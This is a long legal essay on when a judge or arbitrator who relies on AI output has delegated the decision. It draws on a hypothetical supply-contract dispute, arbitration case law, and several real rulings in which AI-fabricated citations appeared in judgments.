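Research help gives the judge material, such as earlier rulings on "wilful default", and leaves the answer open. Drafting help puts into words an answer the judge has already reached. Persuasion changes the judge's answer. In the supply case, the judge might read the argument that a commercial motive does not amount to wilful default, test it against the contract and the authorities, and come to agree. That judge has still decided the question, just as if a barrister had made the argument. Delegation occurs when the judge adopts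 the recommendation as the ruling without testing it.

A judge has delegated the decision to the system, rather than been persuaded by it, if the judge would also have signed the opposite recommendation, written in equally polished prose, without noticing any difficulty. Research on automation bias suggests, however, that judges may not be able to say accurately what they would have done.

### The argument against adopting an answer unweighed

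The case against delegation runs as follows:

1. The law gives the decision to a particular judge.
2. To decide, that judge must weigh the issues that matter to the result.
3. A judge who adopts an answer without weighing it has not weighed those issues.
4. The ruling is therefore not a decision by that judge, even if the outcome is right.

People who find this too strict usually reply either that judges have relied on clerks for generations and nobody calls the result invalid, or that only the outcome matters, so a party who was bound to lose anyway has nothing to complain about.

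The use of clerks is consistent with the first premise, because the law that gives the decision to the judge also allows the judge to have staff and gives the staff no power to decide. The outcome view is a stronger objection. Companies in court do not choose their judge, and they normally can't object if another judge takes over before the trial, so it cannot matter very much in law which individual decides. But the law does require someone who holds the office, has taken the oath and must step aside if biased, and an AI system does not hold the office, however good its answers are.

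In a business dispute between the phone company Vodacom and Nkosana Makate, the inventor of its "Please Call Me" service, South Africa's Constitutional Court held that a court must apply its own reasoning to the material issues and reach a conclusion on them. The South African lawyer Dario Milo argues in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (2026) that a judge who effectively outsources the decision to AI fails in this duty.

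No judge weighs everything in a large commercial file, and judges rely on clerks' summaries for much of it. The premise still holds because it covers only material issues. The judge in the supply case has to consider what the supplier's managers knew and whether their motive matters, but can leave the delivery schedules to a clerk or a machine. The question of the late expert report has no single right answer, and the judge can check the system's answer on the cap only by weighing the arguments. A more accurate method therefore could not replace weighing on either issue, contrary to the outcome view, which treats weighing as just a means of getting the right answer.

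A judge might dispute the third premise, though it looks true by definition, by saying, "I did weigh something. I considered how reliable this system is, and it is usually right." People often accept expert opinions on that basis, and judges do so on minor points when they take a rule from a standard textbook without working it out again. But the parties came to argue about the meaning of "wilful default". If the judge rules for the supplier because of the system's record, the judge has decided the case on an issue that neither side addressed, and the manufacturer's arguments made no difference.

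Some judges sign clerks' drafts with few changes. This is drafting help if the judge told the clerk what to write and then checked the draft, but delegation if the judge barely read it. Outsiders rarely find out when judges delegate to clerks in this way, so the fact that it happens does not show that it is acceptable.

Once a court has determined who made a decision, it must still decide what to do about it. An appeal court could accept that a judge had delegated a ruling but leave the order in place because it was correct. The outcome view is most plausible when applied to remedies, and courts have taken very different positions on it.

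### Arbitrators and their assistants

The closest comparison is commercial arbitration, in which the parties to a business dispute agree to have a private decision-maker resolve it. They usually cannot appeal just because the arbitrator was wrong, so losing parties tend to challenge how the arbitrator worked, and some have complained about the arbitrator's use of assistants.

In 1999, Peter Reynolds, a senior South African attorney, arbitrated a dispute over the sale of a pharmaceutical-benefits business, which had sold for about 49 million rand. The sellers lost their claim for interest. They then learned from the fee schedules that Reynolds's assistant, Dario Milo, had written the first draft of the award, and they asked the courts to set the award aside. Milo describes the case in his article.

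In *Total Support Management (Pty) Ltd and Another v Diversified Health Systems*, Smalberger (2002) gave the Supreme Court of Appeal's judgment upholding the award. He wrote that the question is "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues". Reynolds, the arbitrator, had discussed the issues with Milo throughout and had told him the intended result before the drafting began. Reynolds then spent 15 hours on the draft, reworking it where it did not reflect his views. Nobody produced evidence against this account.

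The award was also partly wrong, because Reynolds had treated one point as common ground when the sellers had never conceded it. Without that mistake, the sellers would presumably have received about 1.8 million rand in interest. Smalberger called the error a cardinal one but let it stand because the parties had agreed that the arbitrator's decision would be final. Parties who agree to accept one person's judgment take the risk of that person's mistakes, but they have not agreed to accept someone else's answer, even if it is better.

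London's Commercial Court considered a similar complaint in *P v Q & Ors* (Popplewell, 2017). Three arbitrators were handling a joint venture dispute with a lawyer as their secretary. The chairman meant to forward the secretary a letter from one side's lawyers, with the question "Your reaction to this latest from [Claimant]?", but sent it to a paralegal at those lawyers' firm. The firm's client then argued that the secretary had really made three procedural decisions. It relied on the email and on the high hours recorded by the secretary and the low hours recorded by two of the arbitrators.

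The London Court of International Arbitration, which ran the proceedings, rejected the complaint about delegation, though it removed the chairman over comments he had made at a conference. The judge, Popplewell, then refused to remove the other two arbitrators. The law firm Bird & Bird reports his finding that an adjudicator can ask for a secretary's views without giving up any part of the decision. The Singapore Institute of Arbitrators reports that the secretary's work included analysing submissions and drafting procedural orders, and that the court did not consider this improper. Popplewell still thought it best practice not to give secretaries any task that amounts to expressing a view on the merits.

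An AI system that writes up a result the judge has already settled is doing roughly what Milo did. One that recommends a result before the judge has formed a view is doing what the English judge advised tribunals to avoid, though he did not treat it as misconduct in itself. Time records will be even less useful as evidence with AI than they were in London, because a system that reads the file in minutes will always have spent less time on the case than the judge, even if the system decided it.

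The claimant in London also argued that the two remaining arbitrators were responsible if the chairman had passed work to the secretary without telling them. This argument failed with the rest of the application, but judges can be in much the same position when a clerk hands over a memo without mentioning that an AI system wrote it. A judge who weighs the memo properly has decided the case, even without knowing its source.

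### The Quebec award

A care home in Montreal claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health body for a period when its beds were available but empty. The contract required notice of a dispute within 90 days, but the care home gave notice nearly three years after the health body's final refusal. An arbitrator heard half a day of argument and dismissed the claim as too late. His own reasoning relied on five authorities that did not exist: an article, three judgments and an arbitral award.

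In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), Judge Sheehan of the Commercial Division of Quebec's Superior Court set aside an arbitral award. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes the ruling as the first publicly reported annulment of an award because of AI-generated reasoning. Sheehan did not object to arbitrators using clerks, research assistants or help with translation, as long as the arbitrator remains responsible for the drafting.

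He gave four reasons why an arbitrator must not delegate the drafting of the decision. The parties chose that arbitrator, the arbitrator must keep deliberations confidential, the public has to be able to trust arbitration, and writing reasons improves the decision. Only the first reason is specific to arbitration. For the last, he quoted the Quebec Court of Appeal's observation that people often discover a first impression is wrong only when they try to justify it. Liu and Li had the same worry about the Shenzhen system. Elsewhere Sheehan argues that computers cannot exercise discretion because they follow programmed logic to a predetermined result. This describes language models poorly, but his conclusion does not depend on it.

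Nobody proved how the arbitrator had used AI, and no expert gave evidence. The judge inferred, on the balance of probabilities, that the arbitrator had delegated his authority, because every source he relied on was fictitious. That is good evidence that the arbitrator had not read his sources, but weaker evidence that a machine chose the result, since he might have made up his mind at the hearing and asked the system only for legal support. Even then, if writing and checking reasons is part of deciding, as the judge believed, the arbitrator had left part of his job undone.

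The inference also works only when the software makes mistakes. Barry Sookman (2026), a Canadian lawyer, calls the false authorities the "smoking gun" in the case. An arbitrator whose software cites real cases accurately could delegate far more without leaving such evidence.

The outcome may have been sound. Quebec's courts have upheld other contractual notice periods, and Sheehan rejected a separate argument that the result was contrary to public policy. But he had to ask how far the failure had affected the award, and he thought a closer look at the law might have led the arbitrator to reconsider. He accepted that slight use of AI, or use on a minor point, might not justify annulment. An appeal court that can examine the merits might also uphold a correct decision despite the flaw.

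### FJL v TGO and the right to a court

Milo calls *FJL v TGO* (Wright, 2026), a South African family case from July 2026, the leading judicial discussion in the common law world of judges delegating decisions to AI. A divorced father wanted to move two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge ordered that the children stay where they were while the father tried to appeal. The father challenged that order before three judges in Johannesburg.

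His lawyers had found 11 discrepancies in the acting judge's judgment, and the mother's lawyers agreed the list was accurate. (Judge Ingrid Opperman's table of them has 12 entries.) Many were wrong references to real cases. Some quotations contained text from a different case. One authority, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", did not exist, yet the judgment cited it in five paragraphs. None of the errors came from the mother's barrister.

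Two of the three judges upheld the order without discussing AI, and both sides accepted that the errors had not made it void. Opperman agreed with the result but wrote a separate judgment. She relied on section 34 of the constitution, which gives everyone the right to have a legal dispute decided by the application of law in a fair public hearing before a court or another independent tribunal.

"Names of non-existent cases are not law", she wrote, because other people must be able to find a source of law and check it. If she had been able to conclude that AI had generated the reasoning and that the true decision-maker was a machine, she would have held that the father had been denied his right to a court. In her view, a judge who hands the decision to a robot also breaks the oath of office.

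She made no finding that the acting judge had used AI. She considered it the most plausible explanation, at least for the invented case, but he had not yet had a chance to respond, and she thought it would be improper to ask him in private. She thought he should explain the discrepancies to a professional disciplinary body. She also searched for reported cases in Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States in which a judge had delegated the reasoning or the outcome to generative AI, and found none.

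The discussion of delegation in *FJL v TGO* is therefore one judge's view of a hypothetical situation, in an opinion that the other two judges did not join. It does not bind other courts. The argument should apply equally to a contract dispute, since section 34 is not limited to family cases.

The father still lost, because Opperman considered his case afresh under real authorities and reached the same result. This is a sensible way to deal with suspected delegation, because whatever happened in the lower court, a judge with the power to decide has now weighed the issues. Fresh consideration would work for the cap in the supply case, but less easily for the late report, because appeal judges normally defer on discretionary rulings and, if nobody discovered the delegation, would be deferring to a choice that no judge had made.

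The Supreme Court of India took a much stricter line in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), which concerned a bank's insolvency claim against a company that had guaranteed a loan. The company tribunal had relied on six authorities. Three did not exist, and the other three had invented paragraphs attributed to them. The appeal tribunal missed this. The Supreme Court set both rulings aside and sent the claim back without deciding who should win. It said that a ruling based on such material is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the material affected the result.

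Opperman quoted this passage but did not follow it. The Indian rule is easy to apply and gives judges a strong reason to check their sources, but it is a poor test of delegation. It would invalidate a decision by a judge who weighed every issue carefully but copied one false reference from a clerk's memo, even though the judge did make the decision, if carelessly. It would also allow a judgment to stand if the judge had signed a flawless AI draft without reading it.

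### What the parties' consent changes

An arbitrator's power comes from the parties' agreement, so the parties can agree to divide it differently. Milo argues that they can give AI a substantial part in resolving their dispute if they know what they are agreeing to. His example is the AI arbitrator that the American Arbitration Association introduced in November 2025 for low-value construction disputes that need no witnesses. The system summarises each side's submissions, and the parties check the summaries. The system then drafts an award, which a trained human arbitrator reviews and finalises.

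A judge who worked this way would receive the draft before forming a view of the case, and the review could easily become a formality. Parties who choose the procedure have accepted that risk, probably because a full arbitration would cost too much for the sum in dispute. But they have also been promised a human review, so an arbitrator who signed the draft unread would be breaking the agreement.

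Consent extends only to what the parties understood. In the 1999 arbitration, nobody had defined the assistant's tasks, and the court had to infer them from the complexity of the case and the size of his fee. Smalberger advised arbitrators to settle such matters in advance. Parties who agree to a human assistant have not obviously agreed to an AI system. Smalberger also wrote that an assistant may never usurp the decision, which is hard to reconcile with his remark that the parties can agree to let an arbitrator delegate. Perhaps he meant that the parties may openly appoint a different decision-maker, but an arbitrator may not substitute one without telling them. National law also sets limits, and in France only a natural person can act as arbitrator in a domestic case.

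The parties' consent has far less effect in court, because a judge exercises a public power that two companies cannot transfer to an AI system by agreement. The supplier and the manufacturer could reach a similar result by settling for whatever sum the system proposes, or by signing a contract that makes the system's interpretation of "wilful default" binding on them and leaves the remaining issues to the judge. They would then be bound by their own agreement rather than by a judge's interpretation of the clause.

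### When a score counts as the decision

A dispute under EU data protection law raised the question of whether a human signature is enough to stop a machine's output from being the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay loans. After a bank refused someone credit, SCHUFA declined to explain in detail how it had calculated the score. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that seriously affect a person. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision.

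The EU Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023, holding that SCHUFA's calculation of the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges were also worried about a gap in the law. If calculating the score counted only as preparation, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank would not be able to.

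The ruling does not help the manufacturer directly, because Article 22 protects human beings and most parties in commercial courts are companies. But the court examined what settled the matter in practice rather than who signed, and that approach can be applied to commercial cases. If a judge always ruled as the system recommended, that would be a reason to investigate but would not prove delegation, just as the 70% agreement rate did not prove that judges deferred to the bail tool.

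The phrase "draws strongly" suits judges less well, because they draw strongly on textbooks and good barristers without delegating anything to them. The bank received a score without reasons, so it could only accept or ignore it. A judge who receives a reasoned recommendation can test the reasons and rely on them as heavily as they deserve. A judge who relies on an answer only because the system produced it is delegating. An unexplained prediction that the cap applies is the closest thing to a credit score that a commercial judge is likely to see.

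### Three versions of the supply case

In the first version, the judge reads the file, hears the parties and provisionally concludes that diverting the goods was wilful default. The judge then asks the AI system for rulings that support the opposite conclusion. It finds an appeal decision, which neither party cited, on a nearly identical clause. The judge reads the decision in full, invites both sides to comment and decides that the cap applies after all. On the late report, the judge uses the system only to list the relevant factors, then admits the report on conditions. This is clearly assistance, although using the AI changed the result on a point worth €3.5 million.

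In the second version, the judge reads the recommendation before the file. The judge checks the argument about motive against the supplier's emails, reads the main authorities, strikes out the claim about industry practice and adopts the rest almost word for word. Copying that much raises questions about the quality of the reasons, as it does when judges copy a party's submissions, but the judge has weighed the meaning of "wilful default" and can explain why the manufacturer's reading fails. The judge gives the late report less attention. The recommendation to exclude it looks routine, and the judge accepts it without considering that the trial is still four months away. The judge therefore decided the cap issue with a lot of help, but probably delegated the ruling on the report.

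In the third version, the judge has two other trials that month. The judge sits through the hearing, asks the system for a draft judgment, confirms that the names and sums are right and that the cited cases exist, and signs it. Every citation is accurate, and the result on the cap is the one an appeal court would have reached. This is still delegation, because the judge never considered whether a supplier that diverts goods for a better price is in wilful default. The manufacturer could not tell this from the text, and its lawyers might well find the judgment clearer than the one in the first version.

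## Reasons for judgment and their review on appeal

A judgment consists of an order and the judge's reasons for making it. In the third version of the supply case, an AI system wrote the reasons and the judge signed them without considering the main question. The manufacturer received a clear, accurately cited explanation of why it had lost €3.5 million, but the explanation did not describe anything the judge had thought. Whether that is good enough depends on why the law requires reasons.

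### What reasons are for

Most legal systems require a judge to explain the result of a contested commercial trial. France imposes the duty in its code of civil procedure, and English courts developed it case by case. US federal judges who try a case without a jury must state their findings of fact and conclusions of law. In Europe, the duty is also part of the right to a fair hearing, which extends to companies. In *Hiro Balani v Spain* (1994), a trademark dispute, the European Court of Human Rights found a breach of that right because Spain's Supreme Court had not answered one of a party's main arguments.

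In *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies* (2000), the English Court of Appeal observed that the duty to give reasons concentrates the judge's mind and makes a sound decision more likely. Reasons also show the losing party, here the manufacturer, how the judge dealt with its reading of "wilful default". Appeal courts need them to check for errors, especially in discretionary rulings, where they cannot simply substitute their own view. Reasons also guide people outside the case, such as other suppliers who want to know when a cap like this one will protect them.

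Under *English v Emery Reimbold & Strick* (2002), the leading English authority, a judge must explain how he or she resolved the issues that were vital to the result, but need not address every argument. If the explanation is inadequate, the appeal court can invite the judge to give further reasons before it considers ordering a retrial. This remedy depends on the judge having had reasons that the judgment left out. A judge who had signed an AI-generated draft without reading it could only invent reasons afterwards or ask the AI system to generate more.

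AI-written reasons can guide other companies if the law in them is right, even if they don't reflect the judge's thinking. They cannot discipline the thinking of a judge who took no part in writing or testing them. It is harder to decide whether they give the losing party and the appeal court what they need.

### How judges reach a result and how they justify it

In 1929, the Texas federal judge Joseph Hutcheson admitted in print that he decided difficult cases by hunch and looked for legal reasons afterwards. Some American scholars took such admissions as proof that judicial opinions were a façade. The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom replied in *The Judicial Decision* (1961) that they had confused how a judge came to think of an answer with whether the judge can justify it.

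The distinction between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they justify it comes from the philosophy of science. A chemist may get the idea for a molecule's structure from a dream, but other chemists will accept or reject it on the experimental evidence. A written judgment likewise sets out the justification for a decision, and omitting the hunch that led the judge to it is no more dishonest than leaving the dream out of a scientific paper.

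On this view, an AI recommendation is another source of ideas for a judge, and that alone is no reason to object to it. But Wasserstrom's defence of the hunch works only if the judge then tests the hunch against the law and is willing to give it up. Similarly, a chemist who had someone else write up convincing experiments, without caring whether they supported the proposed structure, would not have justified that structure.

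### Sound reasons that did not move the judge

Suppose the judge in the supply case suspects, without evidence, that the manufacturer has inflated its claim, and decides out of annoyance to limit the award to €500,000. The judge asks the AI system for reasons to apply the cap. The system writes a sound argument that a commercial motive is not wilful default, and the judge reads it, sees nothing wrong and signs.

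There is a reasonable argument that this satisfies the duty to give reasons. Nobody can inspect a judge's motives, so courts assess the reasons as written. If the published argument supports the order, the manufacturer knows what it has to challenge and an appeal court can decide whether the argument is sound. Judges also regularly endorse reasoning they did not write. On a panel of three, one judge often writes the judgment and the others agree, perhaps for private reasons that differ from the published ones.

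Businesses also want their judgments sooner. Rodriguez, the Texas judge who tested AI drafting on his own election-law trial, had written a 130-page ruling the traditional way. He told Bloomberg Government (*Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*, 2025) that the tools could have produced a checked ruling in two months instead of ten.

One argument against AI-generated reasons is that a judgment states why the judge reached the decision. "I apply the cap because a commercial motive is not wilful default" is untrue if the judge applied it out of annoyance. The AI text hides that annoyance, and if the judge had admitted it, the manufacturer could have complained of an unfair trial. Panels are also an imperfect comparison, because a judge who agrees with a colleague's reasons is supposed to have thought about them first.

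Giving reasons commits a judge to treating similar cases in the same way. A judge who relies on the argument about motive would have to consider lifting the cap for a supplier that withheld goods out of spite, though one who borrowed the argument for a single case may not feel obliged to. Barry Sookman traces the Quebec arbitration ruling to the old maxim that "he who decides must hear", under which a party has been heard only if the person who listened also decides.

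Both sides are partly right. An appeal court that asks only whether the reasons are adequate will look at the text, and this text is adequate. Wasserstrom's distinction suggests a separate test for whether the judge did the job. The judge has given reasons, whoever wrote the words, if he or she accepted the argument as a sufficient ground for the result and would have abandoned the result if the argument had failed. The annoyed judge fails this test because he or she was ready to sign anything that applied the cap.

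The judge's real motive does more lasting harm in the ruling on the late report, where there are sound reasons for either outcome and the appeal court will normally let the judge's choice stand.

### Rationalisation with and without AI

Judges could write respectable reasons for bad decisions long before AI. In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (2019), Liu and Li, who later studied the Shenzhen system, report experiments on how Chinese judges do this. A judge swayed by something irrelevant need not mention it if ordinary legal reasoning leads to the same outcome.

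In the supply case, a judge who disliked the manufacturer could read "wilful" narrowly, find that the supplier's managers believed the contract let them divert the goods, or decide that the manufacturer had not proved its loss. Judges often do each of these for good reasons, so a reader would not suspect bias. Liu and Li used test cases with no real money at stake, and no AI system took part. Their work is evidence that judges can rationalise like this, but it cannot show how often they do so in a commercial court.

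AI drafting could make rationalisation easier by saving effort and by offering several routes to the same result. A judge could ask for the route least likely to lead to a reversal. English appeal courts interpret a contract afresh but seldom disturb a trial judge's findings of fact. A capable model might therefore rest the decision on what the supplier's managers believed, since only the trial judge heard them give evidence. The judge need not mean any harm, because most judges would like to avoid being reversed.

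When a judge rationalises a decision without AI, the written reasons tend to show signs of it, such as an awkward jump in the argument or a point from the losing side that gets no answer. A model will answer every point if asked. The losing side's lawyers can use the same technology to search the judgment for gaps, which partly makes up for this, but they are more likely to find a step that doesn't follow than an unstated motive.

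### Judgments copied from one side

Well before judges had AI, courts had to decide what to do about reasons written by someone other than the judge, usually the winning side's lawyer.

The main English authority arose from a case in the Mercantile Court, which heard commercial cases. According to Kingsley Napley's *Court of Appeal criticises first-instance judgment for "plagiarism" of Counsel's closing submissions* (2013), a father and son called Crinion had set up an investment business and run up large debts on trading accounts with IG Markets, which sued them. The Irish Times' *Dublin father and son lose London appeal over share dealing losses* reports that somebody had forged the father's signature on a power of attorney, and that IG Markets argued he had authorised the son's dealings anyway or accepted them later. The judge found for IG Markets and took almost all of his judgment from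 its barrister's closing submissions.

The Crinions' appeal in *Crinion v IG Markets* challenged the judge's copying rather than the findings about the debts. UK Human Rights Blog's *Electronic plagiarism?* (2013) explains that the problem was that the judge appeared not to have really engaged with the losing side's arguments. One appeal judge, Stephen Sedley, observed that computers had made such copying very easy to do and equally easy to prove. The Court of Appeal still dismissed the appeal because it was satisfied that the judge had considered the Crinions' case. According to New Law Journal's *Judgment* (2013), a judge may use a barrister's text extensively, with acknowledgement, even for the reasoning that decides the case. But the judge must make clear that he or she fully considered the other side's submissions and reached an independent view.

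The US Supreme Court had taken a similar approach in *Anderson v Bessemer City* (1985), an employment case. A city had hired a man as its recreation director over a woman whom the trial judge considered better qualified. The judge told the parties in a short memorandum that the woman would win, asked her lawyer to draft the findings, and let the city respond to the draft in detail. The final findings differed considerably from the lawyer's draft. The Supreme Court criticised judges who copy a party's findings word for word, but held that even copied findings are the trial court's own and that an appeal court may reverse them only if they are clearly wrong.

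The most extensive copying of the three occurred in a Canadian medical negligence case. The trial judge held three doctors, a nurse and a hospital liable for a baby's brain damage and awarded $4 million. Ontario Insurance Law (2013) reports that only 47 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs were mainly in the judge's own words. The rest came largely from the plaintiffs' submissions. York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013) reports that two of three appeal judges ordered a new trial because they thought copying on that scale displaced the presumption that a judge has acted with integrity and impartiality. The third judge found the copying troubling but thought the presumption held.

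In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center*, the Supreme Court of Canada (2013) unanimously agreed with the dissenting judge on the court below. It held that judges should preferably express their conclusions in their own words, but that copying alone does not justify setting a decision aside. The challenger must show that a reasonable observer would conclude that the judge never really considered the issues. The trial judge had rejected some of the plaintiffs' main arguments, which suggested that he had thought about them.

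The court then turned to the merits. Slaw's *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn't Wrong of Itself* (2013) reports that the court upheld liability against only one of the five defendants. The presumption had prevented a retrial, but the court still subjected the judgment to ordinary review and overturned most of it.

Appeal judges upheld these judgments partly because a retrial is expensive and the parties had already had a full hearing. The judges could test the copied reasons against the evidence and correct any mistakes themselves. They also relied on the fact that everyone knew where the copied words had come from.

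### Whether the presumption should cover AI text

When a judge copies a party's submissions, the source is in the court file, so an appeal lawyer can compare the two texts to see what the judge kept, changed and rejected. In *Cojocaru*, that comparison helped to save the judgment. An AI system's draft is not normally in the file, so an appeal court could not tell whether the judge in the supply case had rejected half of it after careful thought or changed nothing.

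The losing party in a copying case has also had a chance to answer the copied arguments, usually because they appeared in the other side's closing submissions, and in *Anderson* because the party could object to the draft. An AI draft may contain arguments that neither party has had a chance to answer. A barrister can also face professional discipline for misleading the court, whereas an AI system has no professional duties.

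AI drafts have one advantage over copied submissions, which offend people because they come from an opponent. Chong (2022) writes in *Justice Shortchanged?* that readers expect a judge to have deliberated from a neutral perspective, and that acknowledging the source does not cure a judgment that largely reproduces one litigant's prose. An AI does not represent either party, so its draft should not give the loser that grievance. The draft may still favour one side, for example if it draws on the longer or better brief.

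Dropping the presumption for every judge who uses AI would be a mistake. Losing parties would routinely demand to know how the judge had written the judgment, and the richest companies would gain most from the extra round of argument. Most of those inquiries would show only that the judge had used a chatbot to tidy the prose.

Courts could keep the presumption but let certain evidence rebut it more easily. Under the Canadian test, a reasonable person might well conclude that a judge had not considered an issue if the reasons on it rest on a case that does not exist, or contain a careful answer to an argument that nobody made. The importance of the false material to the reasoning should matter. Ziegler and Cyr (2026) stress in *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities* that the invented cases were central to the arbitrator's reasoning in the Quebec award. One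 false reference on a side issue suggests poor checking, which is a fault but does not mean that the judge left the decision to a machine.

### How three courts handled false citations

In the CorMedix securities case, the losing side's lawyer identified the errors in the judge's opinion in a letter to him on 22 July 2025. Grassley (2025), the senator who then questioned the judge, lists quotations that do not appear in the judgments cited for them and dismissals described as decisions to let lawsuits proceed. The opinion also wrongly attributed statements about manufacturing to the defendants. These statements were central to the claim, because investors were suing over what the company had told them while it sought approval for a drug.

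The ABA Journal notes that the lawyer was not asking the judge to reconsider the ruling. The judge withdrew it the next day and issued a new opinion on 19 August, again refusing to dismiss the suit. Grassley complained that the new opinion did not mention the old one. Neals pointed to a footnote in which the court said it had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", though the footnote as he quotes it does not mention AI or identify the errors. The result may have stayed the same because the false material had made no difference, or because the judge had settled on the result and his staff found better support for it. A reader of the two opinions could not tell which.

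A Mississippi court had more trouble correcting its errors in a non-commercial case about a state law restricting diversity programmes in schools and universities. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) describes a temporary order from 20 July 2025 that wrongly listed 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, quoted phrases that do not appear in the law, and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record. The state's lawyers pointed out errors two days later. The judge replaced the order with a corrected version that kept the original date, removed the first version from public view, and refused to restore it.

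Judge Wingate (2025) wrote in a letter that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to synthesise public information about the case, and that the court had mistakenly issued an early draft before his chambers had reviewed it. He insisted that the errors did not affect the "core legal reasoning". But the corrected order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a case that does not exist. The news site Mississippi Today had questioned that citation in July 2025, but the judge did not mention it in his October letter. The release of an unreviewed draft can explain the errors in the first order, but it does not explain why the false citation remained in the corrected one.

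On 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeal court, threw out the judge's later injunction against the law and gave the case to another judge. It did not decide whether the law was constitutional, and it imposed no sanction. The majority found that the trial judge had misread Supreme Court precedent, but it did not know whether the reasoning was the judge's or an AI's. It criticised the trial court "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent" for mishandling the law (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*).

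The Fifth Circuit would ordinarily defer to a trial judge's decision on an injunction because injunctions are discretionary. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one of the appeal judges asked at the hearing whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision. The panel did not have to answer that question because the case was given to a new judge.

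The third ruling is the closest to ordinary commercial work. Quebec's Superior Court gave judgment for more than $120 million in a fraud case, and the defendants appealed, alleging that the reasons cite Supreme Court of Canada cases that do not exist. La Presse reported the allegation in March 2026. *Where's the source for this?*, in the Canadian Bar Association's magazine *National*, adds that nobody had confirmed the use of AI. If the cases are fictitious, the appeal judges will have to decide how much of the reasoning depended on them, whether or not AI invented them.

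In each of these cases, people outside the court reported the problem, mostly lawyers for the losing side. A winning party has much less reason to check the citations in its favour, and a losing party that settles or runs out of money may not check them either.

Both American judges have tightened their procedures. Neals now has a written ban on generative AI for research and drafting. Wingate requires a second clerk to review every draft independently, and his staff must print each cited case from a legal database and attach it. Other judges object to bans. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California who uses AI for some first drafts, told Bloomberg Government that courts should "run towards technology, not away from it". Printing the cases seems more useful than a ban because it should stop a case like *Cousins* from reaching the public again even if an intern uses AI.

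### Errors that a citation check will miss

A search of a legal database usually settles whether a case exists in a minute or two, and a journalist can do it as well as a judge. A wrong argument built from real cases is much harder to find. Suppose the AI draft in the supply case reasons as follows:

1. An appeal court has held that "wilful misconduct" in a liability clause requires an intention to cause harm.
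2. "Wilful default" serves the same purpose in this contract.
3. The supplier intended to make a profit, not to cause harm.
4. The cap therefore applies.

The case in the first step is real and the draft quotes it accurately. The emails support the third step. The whole argument depends on the second step, which looks like a harmless link between the other two but may be wrong. "Default" can mean any failure to perform a contract, while "misconduct" suggests something worse. If another clause of this contract uses "wilful misconduct" for a different exception, the parties probably chose the two phrases to mean different things. To notice that, a reader has to know the whole contract and ask why the draft never mentions the other clause.

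Wingate's second clerk might well pass this draft, even with the printed case attached. Its fluent style makes the problem worse, because people often take confused writing as a sign of confused thinking. A plausible misreading of "wilful default" in a judgment signed by a judge can also become an authority that other courts cite, whereas a fabricated case loses its influence once someone exposes it.

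An appeal court can correct the second step if the manufacturer appeals, because the error is on the face of the judgment. The final text is enough for that. It is not enough if the manufacturer's complaint is that the judge never considered the point, or that an AI system's mistake about the trial date led to the exclusion of the late report. For those complaints, the appeal court would need to know how the judgment came about:

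| What the appeal court needs to know | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Whether the judge had a view before seeing the AI text | A dated note of the judge's provisional view |
| What the judge asked for | The full prompts, including any request to support one result |
| What the AI system worked from | The name and version of the system, the documents it received and the passages it retrieved |
| What the judge changed | The original draft and the edited versions |
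| Whether anyone checked the authorities | Copies of the cited cases, marked with who read them |

The original output has to be saved when it is generated, because the same model can give a different answer if the prompt is run again later, and its developer may have replaced it by then. A private draft would be harder to recover than a published order, and the Fifth Circuit could examine even the published first order in the Mississippi case only because the state's lawyers had attached a copy to a later motion.

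Judges have good reasons to resist keeping records of their prompts to AI systems. Courts traditionally protect a judge's notes and drafts so that the judge can try out an idea and drop it without a party using it on appeal. In *United States v Morgan* (1941), the US Supreme Court said that parties should not question a government official about how he reached a decision, any more than they could question a judge. Judges who expected the losing side to read every prompt might stop asking an AI system for the best argument against their own view, which is one of the system's most valuable uses.

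A sealed record would protect most of that privacy. The court could store the prompts and drafts automatically, and the appeal judges could open them only if the judgment itself gave cause for concern, for example by citing a nonexistent authority in an essential step. They could then read the material before deciding whether the parties needed to see any of it. The software would have to date the provisional note, because a judge could otherwise read the recommendation first and backdate the note.

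## Consistency between cases and pressure to conform

An appeal corrects one judgment at a time, and only if the losing party pays for it. Software can compare a judge's draft with thousands of earlier rulings and flag a result that looks unusual before the judge signs it. Chinese courts have used such tools most extensively. In the supply case, the judge might see a warning that courts applied the cap in 90 of 100 similar disputes. Whether that figure should affect the ruling depends on what kind of consistency the law requires.

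### Like cases, precedents and patterns

Treating like cases alike is a principle of fairness, so two suppliers who did the same thing under the same clause should get the same result. A court can apply the principle only after someone decides which similarities matter, and these may include what the suppliers' managers knew.

Precedent binds because of the authority of the court that set it. An English trial judge must follow a Court of Appeal ruling on a point of law even if the judge thinks it was wrong, and one such ruling outweighs any number of trial judgments. Only the legal reasoning behind the ruling is binding, so a judge can properly reach a different result by showing that the new case differs on a fact that the reasoning relied on.

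Matching the statistical pattern of past outcomes means doing what most courts did. It requires no view about which facts matter, and it gives a trial judgment as much weight as an appeal ruling. Suppose the 100 earlier disputes about undelivered goods divide like this:

| What happened | Cap applied | Cap lifted |
|---|---|---|
| The warehouse made a mistake | 90 | 0 |
| Managers knowingly sold the goods to someone else | 0 | 10 |

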